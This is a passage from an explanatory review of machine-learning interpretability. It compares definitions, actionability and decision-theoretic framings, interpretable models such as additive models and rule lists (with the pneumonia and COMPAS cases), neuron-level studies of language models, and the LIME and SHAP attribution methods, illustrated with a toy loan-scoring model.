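Beisbart and Räz object that the distinction between explainability and interpretability is "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which would be odd if every model already was. They usually start with a model they want to understand, not an explanation they want to interpret. Erasmus and colleagues could answer that a printout of the weights is the explanation these researchers start with. Hardly anyone in the field would call a printout an explanation, although it would probably count as one under the very broad definition by Phillips and colleagues.

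Beisbart and Räz would rather treat the two words as synonyms and define both in terms of understanding. They mean what philosophers call objectual understanding, which is understanding a subject or a thing, such as the bank's loan system, and not only why some event happened. It involves being able to answer several types of question. They admit that this may not lead to a unified picture, which puts them closer to Lipton than to Erasmus and colleagues.

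### Broad definitions

Other researchers have proposed definitions broad enough to cover most of the field. Murdoch and colleagues, whom Beisbart and Räz quote, define interpretability as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model". Tim Miller, a computer scientist who draws on philosophy and psychology, equates interpretability with explainability and defines both as the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision.

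The word "or" in the first definition covers both the model and the data, which can give different answers to the same question. In the crate example from Haufe and colleagues, the empty crate's weight matters in the model but not in the data. Both answers fit the definition by Murdoch and colleagues, and the choice between them depends on which is "relevant" to the person asking.

Miller's definition is a little more selective. It seems to exclude algorithmic transparency, because a proof that training converges doesn't reveal the cause of any particular decision. But the cause of the refusal could be the applicant's missed payment and high debt, the 0.4 in the formula, or the past loans that led the training algorithm to choose 0.4. She could also understand the cause by working through the formula or by hearing a one-sentence reason, and Lipton would call only the first transparency. Beisbart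 and Räz say that a similar definition, which requires that people can understand a system's operations, doesn't get us very far until we know what understanding is, and their objection largely applies to these definitions too.

### Four symmetries

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions, including Lipton's, give no formal test for whether a model is interpretable and no principles for designing interpretable models. They count a model as interpretable to a particular person if it meets all four conditions they propose. Each condition is a symmetry, which in mathematics means a transformation that preserves some structure. For example, rotating a square by 90 degrees preserves its shape.

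The most important condition is inference equivariance, which requires that the person can predict the model's outputs. Suppose f is the model, h is the person's mental model of it, and T translates the model's inputs and outputs into terms that the person uses. If the model involves no randomness, the condition is that

T(f(x)) = h(T(x))

for every input x. In other words, it must make no difference whether someone runs the model and translates the result, or translates the input and lets the person predict.

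In the loan model, T might turn "A = 1" into "missed a payment" and a score of 0.5 or more into "refused". Consider a person who believes that the bank refuses people who have both a missed payment and high debt. Another person expects the risk score to be 0.4 for a missed payment plus 0.3 for high debt. The new account changes nothing, so there are only four cases to compare:

| Missed payment | High debt | Loan model's score | Decision, translated | Prediction from "refused if both" | Score predicted by adding 0.4 and 0.3 |
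|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 | Approved | Approved | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | Approved | Approved | 0.4 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | Approved | Approved | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 | Refused | Refused | 0.7 |

The rule "refused if both" always predicts the right decision, so the condition holds for that person. The condition would fail for an applicant who wrongly believes that the bank refuses people with new accounts. She would predict her own refusal correctly, since she has a new account, but she would be right for only four of the eight combinations of the three features.

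The person who adds 0.4 and 0.3 never gets the score exactly right, but if they know the bank refuses at 0.5, they will predict every decision correctly. So whether the loan model is predictable for this person depends on which output they try to predict. They would also be wrong about how the model works, because they would think the two facts contribute separately.

Barbiero and colleagues accept this sort of problem and say that being able to predict a model is "essential (but not enough)". Another difficulty is that guaranteeing correct predictions requires checking every possible input. The loan model has eight, but a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. Nobody could check that many, although the number of atoms in the observable universe, which they say is smaller, is roughly 10⁵⁰ times larger. They add the remaining conditions to deal with these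 difficulties.

**Information invariance** requires a much smaller summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the output. For the loan score, the summary could leave out the new account, and for the decision it would need to record only whether the applicant has both problems. A person would then have to check only the possible summaries. This works well if the summary is as easy to produce as it is here. If a deep network turns an image into a few summary variables, the person can check the step from those variables to the output, but the step from the image to the variables may be no easier to understand than before.

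**Concept-closure invariance** requires the model's variables to mean the same as the person's words. Barbiero and colleagues define a concept as a set of descriptions together with the objects that fit them. Translating "black" as the French "noir" is therefore fine, because both words fit the same objects, but translating it as "un" is not. In the loan case, the bank might count a debt as high if it exceeds half a year's income. An applicant who considers such a debt modest would mistranslate B and wrongly expect approval. Even a small decision tree fails this condition if its questions are about individual pixels.

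**Structural invariance** requires that the model belongs to a family that the person can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a model that is likely to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is present. A student who can only add up separate contributions cannot represent this model, but a researcher who can also include a correction for both inputs being present can. The loan score is a similar case. It is 0.1 for an applicant with neither problem, 0.3 with only the missed payment and 0.2 with only the debt. Someone who thinks additively would add 0.2 for the missed payment and 0.1 for the debt, and so expect 0.4 for an applicant with both, but the model gives 0.8.

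The conditions together exclude most feature attributions, because these work on the original inputs and provide no smaller summary. They also exclude unconstrained deep networks in medical risk scoring, where doctors need to know that a worse value of a risk factor never lowers the predicted risk. Networks that first predict human-named concepts and then use another network to map those concepts to the output are excluded too, because people can't reason about the last step.

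It is less clear that the four conditions are what people mean by interpretability. Barbiero and colleagues hypothesize that the four are sufficient, but concede that some desirable properties, such as simplicity, have no agreed formal definition. Their case rests largely on showing that properties researchers already value, such as sparsity and faithfulness, follow from the conditions, and they call on others to do this systematically. Krishnan would presumably reply that properties taken from a confused literature are a poor standard.

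Barbiero and colleagues also discuss the view of Kevin Murphy, who wrote a well-known machine-learning textbook, that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will, because it depends on the user and the task. They answer that three of their four conditions refer to a particular person, so one definition can give different verdicts for the student and the researcher. This answer is good but incomplete. A definition of "fits" can be universal even though the same shoe fits only some people. But a foot is easy to measure, whereas Barbiero and colleagues assume that the set of models a person can reason about is given. Somebody would have to determine that set by experiment before anyone could apply the definition.

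The definition also does not unify Lipton's senses of interpretability. Prediction in a familiar form is close to simulatability, and shared concepts are close to decomposability, but none of the conditions concerns the training procedure, and most post hoc methods don't qualify. Barbiero and colleagues have therefore combined two of the senses into a stricter one and left out the rest. That is reasonable if they say so, but someone who cares about a proof of convergence could fairly object that the definition addresses a different question.

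### Judging interpretability by what it enables

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) focus less on defining interpretability than on how people use it. They call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights about a model that guide actions towards some goal outside interpretability research. They define an action as a decision that people would not have made without the insight. They rate work by how precisely it specifies the action and by how much evidence there is that the action helps. A paper whose findings "could inform safety research" rates low on both. As an example of work that rates high, they cite researchers who extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

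Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other. A method that uses a language model's internal patterns to steer it should also be compared with simply asking the model to behave differently. They cite a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered models better than interpretability methods did. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers criticised 21.8% of the submitted papers as not actionable enough.

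The researcher David Bau has defended curiosity-driven work because nobody yet knows which techniques will prove useful. One of the successes that Orgad and colleagues list somewhat supports him. Researchers studying how language models learn from their prompts found components, called induction heads, that find earlier occurrences of the current text and continue it the same way. The finding later influenced the design of Mamba, a new type of network. Someone judging it by its immediate use might have rated it poorly. Orgad and colleagues agree that not all work has to be useful straight away, so they disagree with Bau mainly about emphasis.

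Hullman (2026), in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, shares the aim but finds such guidance too loose. If an explanation doesn't improve people's performance on a task, the explanation may be bad, the task may have been too easy, or people may have misunderstood the scoring. She wants researchers to specify a decision problem, which consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the information people see, and a score for each combination of action and state. The researchers also need to know how often each state occurs with each piece of information.

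The formal version is in Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They compare people with an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant probabilities and makes the best use of the information. Suppose a bank employee has to predict whether applicants will default, and scores one point for each correct prediction. Assume that the loan scores are accurate, so that 80% of applicants with a score of 0.8 default, and that the four combinations of missed payment and high debt are equally common. On average, 35% of applicants default. Someone who knew only this could do no better than always predict repayment, and would be right 65% of the time. An ideal reasoner who also sees the features would predict default only for applicants with both problems, and would be right in

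(0.9 + 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 4 = 80%

of cases. The difference of 15 percentage points is what Guo and colleagues call the theoretic value of explanation. If it is tiny, there is little point in testing explanations on that task.

This number doesn't depend on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation that can be calculated from the features and the model's output alone adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. Such an explanation can therefore help people only if they fall short of the ideal, which they do. How far they fall short determines what Guo and colleagues call the human-complementary value, which is the part of the possible gain that people's own judgement doesn't already capture. The behavioural value is the actual improvement when people get the explanation.

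Suppose the employee believes that applicants with new accounts default and others don't. If half the applicants in each group have new accounts, the employee will be right 50% of the time, which is worse than always predicting repayment. An explanation that corrected this belief could raise accuracy to 80%. That gain of 30 points is twice the theoretic value, and it would overstate what the explanation contributed, because telling the employee the average default rate would have been enough to achieve half of it. Guo and colleagues regard such results as a sign of a badly designed task.

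The proof applies only when the model is fixed and the uncertainty is about the world, such as whether an applicant will repay. If an auditor doesn't know which of two models they are dealing with, an explanation based on internal computations may differ between the models even when their inputs and outputs are the same. In that case, even an ideal reasoner can learn something new from it. One demonstration by Guo and colleagues seems to be such a case. The task was to judge whether a network's training data included toxic comments, using explanations that listed patterns from inside the network. The explanations improved the accuracy of a language model standing in for the auditors by at most 4 percentage points, well short of what was possible.

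Orgad and colleagues keep the concept of interpretability, but define interpretability work broadly as anything that aims to explain or analyse a model. This includes all of Lipton's senses without choosing one. In effect, they also adopt his demand that post hoc explanations serve a stated purpose, and extend it to the whole field. If prompting serves that purpose better, it makes sense to use prompting, so in practice their position is close to Krishnan's advice.

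Decision theory is also neutral between many of the senses of interpretability, but it can make some of them precise. If the unknown state is the model's output and people score points for predicting it, the decision problem tests something close to inference equivariance on a sample of inputs. If the state is whether an applicant will repay, it tests whether explanations improve lending decisions. Hullman suggests asking people for probabilities as well as decisions, to learn whether they missed the information in an explanation or failed to apply it. She grants that the choice of decision problem remains subjective.

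The choice matters because, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary highlighting system, an explanation can help with a task without being faithful. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words LIME picked out improved accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words improved it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. Orgad and colleagues ask for faithfulness when developers use an explanation to modify a model. But a bank that scored explanations only by how well its employees predicted defaults could end up with false ones that improved those predictions, and these would be of little use to a refused applicant who wanted to contest the decision.

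## Models simple enough for a person to follow

A bank can avoid false explanations if its loan model is simple enough for people to read, because the model is then its own explanation. Researchers call such models inherently interpretable, or interpretable by design. Most of them take one of a few forms, any of which can express the toy loan model's decisions.

A sparse linear model uses only a few features. The bank could refuse anyone for whom 0.4A + 0.3B is 0.5 or more, which gives the same decisions as the original formula. A decision tree would first split applicants by whether they have missed a payment, then split those who have by whether their debt is high. A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the decision. Here the bank needs only one rule, which refuses applicants who have both a missed payment and high debt, and it approves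 everyone else.

As Lipton pointed out, people can follow these models only if they are short. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, cites an estimate from psychology that people can keep at most seven things in mind at once, give or take two. She thinks sparsity is often a useful measure of interpretability for tabular data, but that no single definition of interpretability works in every field.

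### A curve for each feature

In a linear model, every extra year of age has to add the same amount of risk. A generalised additive model drops this restriction and gives each feature its own curve. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, wrote it as

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the average outcome the model predicts, β₀ is a baseline, and each f is a curve giving one feature's contribution. The function g converts the outcome to a scale on which contributions can be added, which for probabilities is usually the logarithm of the odds. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Since no curve depends on the other features, anyone can plot a feature's curve and see its full effect on the score.

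That also means the model can't represent features that work together, like the missed payment and the high debt. Caruana and colleagues therefore add terms for some pairs of features and display them as heat maps. Their method first fits the best additive model, then searches its errors for pairs worth adding.

Suppose they applied it to the toy loan score, with the four combinations of missed payment and high debt equally common. The best additive fit (by squared error) is 0.4A + 0.3B. This is 0.1 too low for applicants with both problems or neither, and 0.1 too high for applicants with only one, so the pair term would add 0.1 for the first group and subtract 0.1 for the second. The result gives the same scores as the original formula, but a missed payment now seems to contribute 0.4 instead of 0.2. Even when people can read the whole model, the contribution of a single feature depends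 partly on how the developer divides up joint effects.

### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Good predictions would let hospitals admit those patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

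But another system in the project, which learned readable rules, had produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This was a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home people who badly needed treatment.

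The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same thing, and they knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma patients. They worried more about patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received especially aggressive care, for example, a network might rate them as low-risk too, and the error would be hard to detect. The project went ahead with logistic regression.

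Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on one of the project's datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model had one term for each feature and 10 for pairs of features, and the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. A doctor can see that this is wrong and delete the term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The model also lowered the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The original researchers had not noticed either effect.

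An accuracy score would not have exposed the problem. Asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that rated them as safe would have predicted their survival well. The additive model exposed the problem because one term contains everything asthma contributes on its own, and a doctor can compare that term with what they already know.

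The doctor still has to explain the patterns the model shows. In the same model, the risk rises gradually with age but jumps at about 67 and again at about 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the jump at 67. They aren't sure whether the jump at 86 reflects how doctors treat very old patients or is an artefact. The doctor also can't tell from the data how high to redraw the asthma term, because so few asthma patients went without intensive care.

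The model in their other case study has readable terms, but too many for a person to follow the whole model. It uses 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Caruana and colleagues show only the six terms that add most to the risk of each of three patients. For one patient, these included 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. They say that people can fully "understand" the model's predictions, but also that six terms can't give a complete explanation. In Lipton's vocabulary, the model is largely decomposable but not simulatable.

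### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, developers should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. She says such an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box, and wherever the two disagree, the explanation is wrong. Rudin concludes that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust the explanations, and so can't trust the black box either.

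That conclusion seems too strong. Anyone with access to both models can run them on a particular case and see whether they agree. An explanation can also match the model exactly on a limited set of cases, as 0.1 + 0.2A does for every loan applicant without high debt.

Rudin's more serious objection is that even when the two models agree, they may do so for different reasons. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, and COMPAS does not seem to be linear. So the linear model could have used race even if COMPAS didn't, and comparing their outputs would not reveal this.

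As an alternative she offers a rule list that another algorithm learned from data. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three.

According to Rudin, this list is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks had an independent 1% chance of mistyping each piece, about 73% of the forms would contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A judge can also see that the list ignores the seriousness of the current crime and allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know this.

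Being readable doesn't make the list fair. It treats men aged 18 to 20 more harshly than women of the same age, which many people would object to. But they can see the difference in treatment by reading one line, whereas people arguing about race in COMPAS have to guess at a secret formula.

### What simplicity costs

Lipton worried that patients' health might suffer if doctors insisted on transparent models. Rudin replies that there is often no such trade-off, because complex and simple models usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved performance much more.

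Caruana and colleagues' results mostly support her. On the pneumonia data, the additive model with pairs reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests (both combine many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. On the readmission data, it nearly tied with boosted trees, and logistic regression scored about 0.03 lower.

But simplicity did reduce performance in the 1990s project, where logistic regression scored 0.77 on one dataset and the neural networks scored 0.86. The network also beat logistic regression in Lipton's intensive care study. Whether someone has already turned the raw records into meaningful features seems to matter. Creating such features is much harder for images, although Rudin thinks some forms of interpretability are possible there without losing accuracy.

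This is a serious limitation in medicine, where many applications involve images. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) doubts that simple architectures are feasible there. He is more hopeful about networks with some interpretable components, such as one that examines mammograms using the case-based reasoning of radiologists.

Grote also considers a more radical view, on which accuracy matters more than explanation. On this view, people can rely on an opaque model that does well in tests, just as patients take drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. Grote replies that a model's test results transfer to new settings less reliably than the results of a randomised drug trial. For example, many models that seemed to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays were relying on text markers in the picture or on the position of the patient's shoulders. This is a good reason to look inside a model,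 though Grote grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere.

Lipton and Rudin disagree less than they seem to. Lipton objects to giving up accuracy for interpretability, and Rudin says only that this isn't always necessary. A hospital can check whether it faces this trade-off by training both an interpretable model and an opaque one, and Rudin accepts opaque models as a baseline for this comparison. If the opaque model is much better, Rudin's argument that explanations of such models can be unfaithful still applies, but so does Lipton's argument that using a less accurate model could mean worse care for patients.

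### Whether people catch the errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works notice its mistakes, as the pneumonia case might suggest. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Each participant saw a model with either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and saw either its coefficients and predictions or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments with the same predictions, so any differences between the groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

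In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were best at guessing the predictions, so simulatability improved. But on typical apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who were given the eight-feature model with its workings hidden. Following the model more closely would have improved their estimates, because it was more accurate than they were.

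The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued this apartment far too highly. People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A repeat with prices closer to the American average gave the same result.

In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd layout, or that guessing the model's prediction had anchored them on a high price. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and people who saw the coefficients still did worse, so anchoring on their own guesses can't be the whole explanation. The difference was no longer significant when the screen warned that the combination of rooms was unusual.

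These participants were laypeople looking at one linear model, and doctors or engineers might do better. The researchers could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the misleading apartment. I think this difference in expertise best reconciles the experiments with the pneumonia case.

Caruana and colleagues were looking for flaws in the model, whereas the participants were trying to price individual apartments. A readable model may be very useful to the people who check it before release but do little for the people who use it.

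### How hard the questions are for a computer

Researchers can also assess interpretability without testing people, by measuring how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) did this in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* for linear classifiers, neural networks and a type of decision diagram that includes decision trees. For a given question, they count one type of model as more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first type belongs to an easier class of computational problems.

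For the refused loan applicant with all three features, the questions would be these:

- What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? Changing one fact is enough, either the missed payment or the high debt.
- What is the smallest set of facts that guarantees the decision? The missed payment and the high debt together guarantee a refusal, whether or not the account is new.
- If only some facts are fixed, how many of the possible cases lead to each decision? Of the four possible applicants with a missed payment, the model refuses two.

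All of this is trivial with three features. The table shows the worst case as models grow. "Easy" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, and "hard" means that, on standard assumptions, no method can guarantee this.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
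| Smallest set of facts that guarantees it | Hard | Easy | Harder still |
| Whether a given set of facts guarantees it | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Number of possible cases with each decision | Easy | Hard | Hard |

Linear models are easier for a computer to analyse than decision diagrams, such as decision trees, on some questions and harder on others. In a linear model, the computer can rank the features by how strongly they push towards the decision and keep the top ones until the rest can't reverse it. A decision tree has no such ranking, because a feature may matter on one branch and not on another. But counting the cases that lead to a given decision is easy in a tree, because the computer can add them up from the endpoints to the root. In a linear model it has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, and no general shortcut is known.

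Neural networks are never easier than the other two model types, which fits the common belief that they are harder to interpret. For counting, though, linear models are in the same complexity class as networks. This is partly because the comparison considers exact answers in the worst case; good approximations are easy to compute for linear models but not for networks.

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) found in *Additive Models Explained* that the smallest set of facts that guarantees an additive model's decision is easy to compute if every feature has only a few possible values. With continuous features, this is still easy if the model's curves are smooth and made of polynomial pieces, but hard if they are neural networks. Even with few values per feature, it can be hard to tell whether a feature ever affects a decision, because it may change the score without ever pushing it across the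 threshold. Checking whether it ever does can require a search through combinations of all the other features' values.

Barceló and colleagues study how much computation it takes to produce certain explanations of a model, and their ranking of models depends on which explanation is requested. They don't claim to have found the definitive notion of interpretability. A computer can quickly find the smallest change to an input that would alter the output of a linear model with a million features, although no person could work through that model.

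### Meaningful parts in large networks

A large neural network is too big to fit on a page, but its parts might still have meanings a person can understand. For years most researchers doubted that individual neurons did, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, superposition, was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so unrelated concepts share neurons.

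Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In Cammarata's view, a neuron usually starts with one use and then takes on related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

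The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata says people should treat the number as a rough guide rather than a precise measurement.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, reports more exact tests on a different model. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier. The paper also reports that some individual neurons have unrelated roles.

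In November, Anthropic published similar findings in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, though the same neuron could still serve different purposes on different occasions. One neuron, for example, promotes the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap also found that recalling a fact usually involves many neurons, but that these generally represent concepts related to the fact.

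The company Guide Labs tries to build meaningful parts into a model during training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting language model, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They compiled a library of over 33,000 concepts and inserted a concept layer just before the model's final step. The score of each possible output word is then an exact sum of contributions, much as in an additive model, but with concepts in place of input features. Developers can strengthen or suppress a concept directly, as a doctor can redraw the asthma term.

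Madsen and colleagues report that the layer causes a small loss in performance that does not grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models whose developers had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. But the model also has a channel for whatever the library misses, so not everything passes through named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes such side channels as giving up some fidelity for capability. The concept layer makes up only 4% of the model's parameters. The sum explains how the concepts lead to a word, but not how the rest of the network arrived at the concepts.

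These findings support the case for decomposability, since many of the intermediate calculations in a large network now seem to have an intuitive meaning. The evidence is weaker for the weights that connect these calculations, and the neuron studies don't cover the attention layers, which move information between words.

Switching off a model's weakest neuron activations does very little for simulatability, which depends on how much work a person would have to do to work through the model's computation. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they tested increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. That still leaves 320 neurons in each layer for every word or word fragment. At one second per neuron, a person would take over five minutes to work through one layer, and no one could compute an activation that quickly, because each one combines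 many inputs.

Larger models make this worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous study of 23 open models, measured how many neurons each model needs to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each word fragment grew about twentyfold.

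## Approximating a model with simpler mathematics

People who can't follow a model may still be able to follow a simpler one that behaves much like it. The simpler model can approximate the original around one case or everywhere, and its coefficients often serve as attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to an output. Most of these methods work on any model a developer can run. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 24 of the 34 respondents had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques for it.

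### A linear model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the local surrogate that Lipton criticised. It explains one output in five steps:

1. Describe the case as a list of components that people can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with some randomly chosen components removed.
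3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a few components.

Formally, LIME looks for the explanation g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model, z is an altered copy of the original x, and z′ is the list of components that the copy still has. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from x and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. L is therefore the surrogate's squared error, with copies closer to x counting more. Ω penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues use it to rule out explanations with more than a fixed number of components, such as ten.

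For the refused loan applicant, removing a component can mean resetting a feature to 0. Suppose each reset multiplies a copy's weight by w. The best linear fit then gives the missed payment a coefficient of

0.2 + 0.4/(1 + w)

because 1/(1 + w) is the weighted share of copies that still have high debt, and the 0.4 counts only for those. The coefficient is 0.4 if all copies count equally (w = 1) and 0.52 if w = 0.25. High debt gets 0.3 or 0.42, and the new account gets 0. This is the whole surrogate for w = 0.25, leaving out the new account:

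| Missed payment | High debt | Weight | Loan model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.8 | 0.784 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.364 |
| No | Yes | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.264 |
| No | No | 0.0625 | 0.1 | −0.156 |

The surrogate is almost right for the applicant, but it gives an absurd negative risk for someone with neither problem because it was fitted to match the model near the applicant.

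Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on sparse linear models and decision trees that used at most ten words for any text, so the researchers knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of them on average. A rival method, which approximated the whole model and took the gradient of the approximation, found far fewer. This is encouraging, but models this simple least need a surrogate. The test also checked only which words LIME picked, not how much weight it gave them.

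LIME has also exposed faults in models. One classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting" from the posts' headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts containing that word were about atheism. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier was right only 57.3% of the time.

In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students who looked at its predictions, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the image patches that LIME highlighted, 25 did. The same students answered both times, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

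LIME cannot explain some kinds of model behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of image patches can explain. Another weakness is LIME's reliance on randomly altered copies of the input. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identified the sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty in its explanations.

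### Dividing up the difference from a baseline

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis for SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). The method starts from a baseline, such as another applicant, and switches the features one at a time to the values of the case it is explaining. It records how much the output changes at each step. Because the order can matter, it averages over all possible orders:

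φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. Here n is the number of features, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S have been switched. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

The baseline is an applicant with neither problem. Adding the missed payment first raises the score from 0.1 to 0.3, a change of 0.2. Adding it after the high debt raises the score from 0.2 to 0.8, a change of 0.6. The missed payment gets the average of these changes, 0.4. High debt gets 0.3 by the same calculation, and the new account gets 0. These add up to 0.7, the difference between the score with both problems (0.8) and the baseline score (0.1).

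Lundberg and Lee proved that no other way of adding up contributions satisfies three conditions:

- **Local accuracy.** The baseline output and the attributions add up to the model's output for the case.
- **Missingness.** A feature that is absent from the case gets zero.
- **Consistency.** If developers change the model so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall.

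LIME's usual weights violate at least one of these conditions. In the loan example, the surrogate gives the applicant 0.784 instead of 0.8. But Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if each copy that keeps k of the n features gets the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. These weights have little to do with similarity. With ten features, a copy that keeps only one of them counts as much as a copy that keeps nine, and 70 times as much as a copy that keeps five. So a Shapley explanation is local in the sense that it concerns one output, but it draws heavily on cases that look nothing like the one it explains.

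The different weights can also change the result. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed an image detector in a case where a shape lay across three patches. LIME gave each patch about 1/4. With a blank image as the baseline, each patch's Shapley value would be 1/3, because the three values must add up to 1.

The uniqueness proof depends on a definition of what it means for a feature to be absent, and people can reasonably choose different baselines. If the bank compares the refused applicant with someone who also missed a payment but has low debt, the missed payment gets 0 and the debt gets 0.5. If it instead uses the average of the four combinations, and they are equally common, the missed payment gets 0.25 and the debt gets 0.2.

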